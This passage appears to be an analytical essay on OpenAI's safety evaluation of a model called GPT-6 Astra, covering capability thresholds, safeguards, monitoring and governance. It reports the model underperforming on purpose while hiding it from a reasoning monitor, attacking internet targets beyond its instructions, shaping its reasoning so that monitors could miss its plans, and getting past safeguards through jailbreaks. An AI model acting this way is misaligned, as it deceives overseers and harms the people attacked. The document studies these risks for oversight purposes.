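| Keep watch and revise | Review the safeguards if they seem to be failing or the product changes significantly | How much change is significant |

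### Measuring ability when the model refuses

Like Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI treats even a test without refusals as a lower bound on a model's capability. It sometimes tested GPT-6 Astra using a version that seldom refuses, but for the biology tests that check for High capability, it ran the ordinary model and counted every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's mark for High |
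|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The correction changed the outcome of only one test, on knowledge people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. Judging from the scores, Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and declined to answer another 16 fully. Counting all 16 as correct probably overstates its ability. But leaving them out, as SecureBio does in its own tests, still gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra therefore passed three of the four marks under either correction, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology.

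OpenAI also ran the harder tests, which check for Critical capability, on a helpful-only version of Astra. The two versions scored about the same. The ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only one 0.35 at predicting how mutations affect a human protein, where the threshold was 0.60. They scored 0.42 and 0.45 at predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals, where the threshold was 0.75. OpenAI chose these thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that setting them was difficult. Astra fell well short of both, so a modest error in the thresholds wouldn't have changed the result.

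Deliberate underperformance could have lowered Astra's test scores. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on the WMDP questions and hide it, and a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The monitor caught nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it held back in the real tests, but it does weaken any finding that a model is below a threshold. A finding that a model is above a threshold is more reliable, because a model can't produce a working exploit by underperforming.

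### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On September 1, after more tests, it said that Astra met the Critical threshold.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

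The benchmark evidence was impressive but hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the flaws from training. In one task, it couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on it, and used two previously unknown flaws.

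OpenAI also had its own experts supervise Astra while it attacked real software in a laboratory. They could stop it for safety but couldn't give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser, though the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

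Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that it didn't apply. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which seems right given how quickly Astra had improved on Sol.

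### The rule to halt development

Under the framework, a Critical label requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18, 2026. That day, it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI released Astra 16 days later. The rewrite doesn't seem to have been public by then, and Astra's system card uses the old definition of Critical almost word for word.

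OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, then continued smaller projects under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until August 28. It also put on hold any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new controls.

Whether this satisfied the rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. On September 1, OpenAI said its safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. Those are sensible aims, but an outsider can't measure whether the safeguards meet them. OpenAI may have had a more exact internal standard. The public can't tell whether development stopped until the standard was ready, or whether the company wrote the standard around what it had already built.

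Anthropic's policy is looser on this point. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

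### Testing the safeguards that will ship

Bowen and colleagues want developers to test the released version of a model as well as the unrestricted one. OpenAI partly disagrees. In its framework, it calls rerunning the capability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach" and asks for a separate test of each safeguard. This is reasonable because a model that refuses a benchmark's standard wording may still comply when an attacker rephrases the request.

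For Astra, OpenAI therefore relied heavily on attempts to get past the safeguards. On one set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% of requests, compared with 5.8% for Sol. The gap exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI's attacking models had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, so Astra hadn't simply memorised them.

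Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which has to unlock forbidden work without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them. The firms' results are therefore only modest evidence that few serious jailbreaks remained.

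In SecureBio's test, the stricter safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% with Sol. But they also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

The clearest comparison concerns security work. OpenAI gave the model the same kinds of task with the public safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, its looser setting for vetted defenders:

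| Share of tasks completed | Public default | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences, Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences, Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra can do most of this work, so the low scores in the public column come from its safeguards. OpenAI chose the tasks as examples of useful defence, so the gap of almost 90 points on exploits shows how much help the default withholds from unverified defenders, but not how much harm it prevents. Under Daybreak Blue, which has its own limits, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced cyber requests.

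OpenAI's next two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, show how a threshold changes the default. OpenAI released them on September 22, and they are cheaper and less capable than Astra. It rated both High in cybersecurity and gave them the safeguards from GPT-5.6 instead of the new ones it had built for Astra.

### The weight of a finding that a model is below a threshold

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. OpenAI came to much the same conclusion about Astra in biology. Both developers needed safeguards against people trying to make existing weapons, but their policies didn't require the stronger protection meant for novel ones.

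These findings need better evidence than the finding that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, because a mistake would leave the public with safeguards that are too weak instead of too strict. But the most direct test, making a novel weapon with the model's help, would be unsafe, so both companies have to rely on substitutes, such as predicting how a harmless protein will behave.

### Judging the risk that remains

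After testing the safeguards, OpenAI's staff write a report on the ways severe harm could still happen. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reads it and can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

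OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The company published a summary of the report without details that could help attackers. One reassuring result in the summary comes from a test in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with Sol.

Other results were worrying. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra went after targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, but ordinary customers won't always write such careful instructions.

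Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told the models to write their reasoning in a particular way, Astra did so in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. A model with this much control over its reasoning could in principle hide its plans from a monitor. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better, and in one test they caught every attack on a decoy target.

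OpenAI's monitoring of customers' work also has gaps. It doesn't cover one of the company's older programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In some other cases, the system can raise an alert but can't stop the work.

The framework doesn't explain how to weigh these results against each other. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but sets no numerical threshold. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a severe attack, the safeguards stop 99% of them, and one in 100 of the rest succeeds. That would mean about one severe attack every ten years. Executives could disagree strongly about whether this is sufficient, and each could still claim to be following the framework.

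AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar criticism of the 2025 version. It called the document clearly better than the previous one but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for models that act against their developer's wishes. The critic didn't consider the framework much of a commitment because the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how sure OpenAI must be. The decision on Astra supports this criticism, since OpenAI published a great deal of evidence but no standard that would have forced it to delay the release if the results had been somewhat worse.

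### Access after release

OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3. The public version refused advanced cyber requests. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for such work, and Daybreak Blue customers were to get access later.

Under this arrangement, a mistake in vetting exposes Astra's full abilities to one organisation that OpenAI can identify, whereas a flaw in the public safeguards could expose them to anybody. Starting with a small group also lets the company learn from real use before it admits more people.

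Continued monitoring is expensive. The system OpenAI announced in August has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Developers therefore have a financial reason to reduce monitoring once a model seems well behaved, so it matters who decides whether the evidence justifies doing so.

Test results can also stop a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence than any written rule that the tests affect decisions, since the delay presumably cost the company money.

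OpenAI has kept changing its process since then. In early November, it introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes three stages of safeguards. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them to customers. This approach fits the July incident better than a framework concerned mainly with release, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

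### Developers as judges of their own models

The main objection to this process is that the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. OpenAI set the thresholds Astra had to meet, and its leadership both appoints the advisory group and decides whether to follow the group's advice. A company that has spent heavily on a model has an obvious reason to find it safe enough to sell. The process leaves so many choices to judgement that the company may be able to reach that conclusion without being dishonest.

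Outsiders also tested Astra, and OpenAI published unwelcome results from them, the best example being AISI's simulated attacks. But outside testers work under conditions that the developer sets. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. Astra often mentioned being tested, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way. AISI couldn't complete its tests of how easy Astra is to monitor as an agent. Under the framework, OpenAI promises outside tests of capability only when it thinks they are warranted, available and feasible, and the testers have no veto.

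Evaluators who work inside a company could watch tests as they happen, including those the company later decides not to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The evaluators' independence would depend on who pays them, whether the company can remove them, and whether they can speak publicly about what they find.

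Auditors could check whether a company followed its own rules. For example, an auditor could have examined whether OpenAI specified a Critical standard before it resumed development. Such audits would be most useful if the rules were clear enough for an auditor to tell when a company had broken them. On September 29, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the Associated Press described it as a way for them to "self-police".

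The law adds some duties that a company can't drop by rewriting its policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. The document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons, even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Legal requirements can therefore make a company assess dangers that its own policy leaves out. But California's law mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and they still set their own thresholds.

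On November 30, OpenAI called for leading developers to agree on shared capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. It argued that common rules would keep cautious companies from losing out to careless ones. A developer would first have to show that it can monitor its model well enough. That is a demanding requirement for OpenAI because Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Shared thresholds would stop a developer from choosing a convenient threshold for itself, but unless someone else also ran or checked the tests, it could still decide that its own model had passed.
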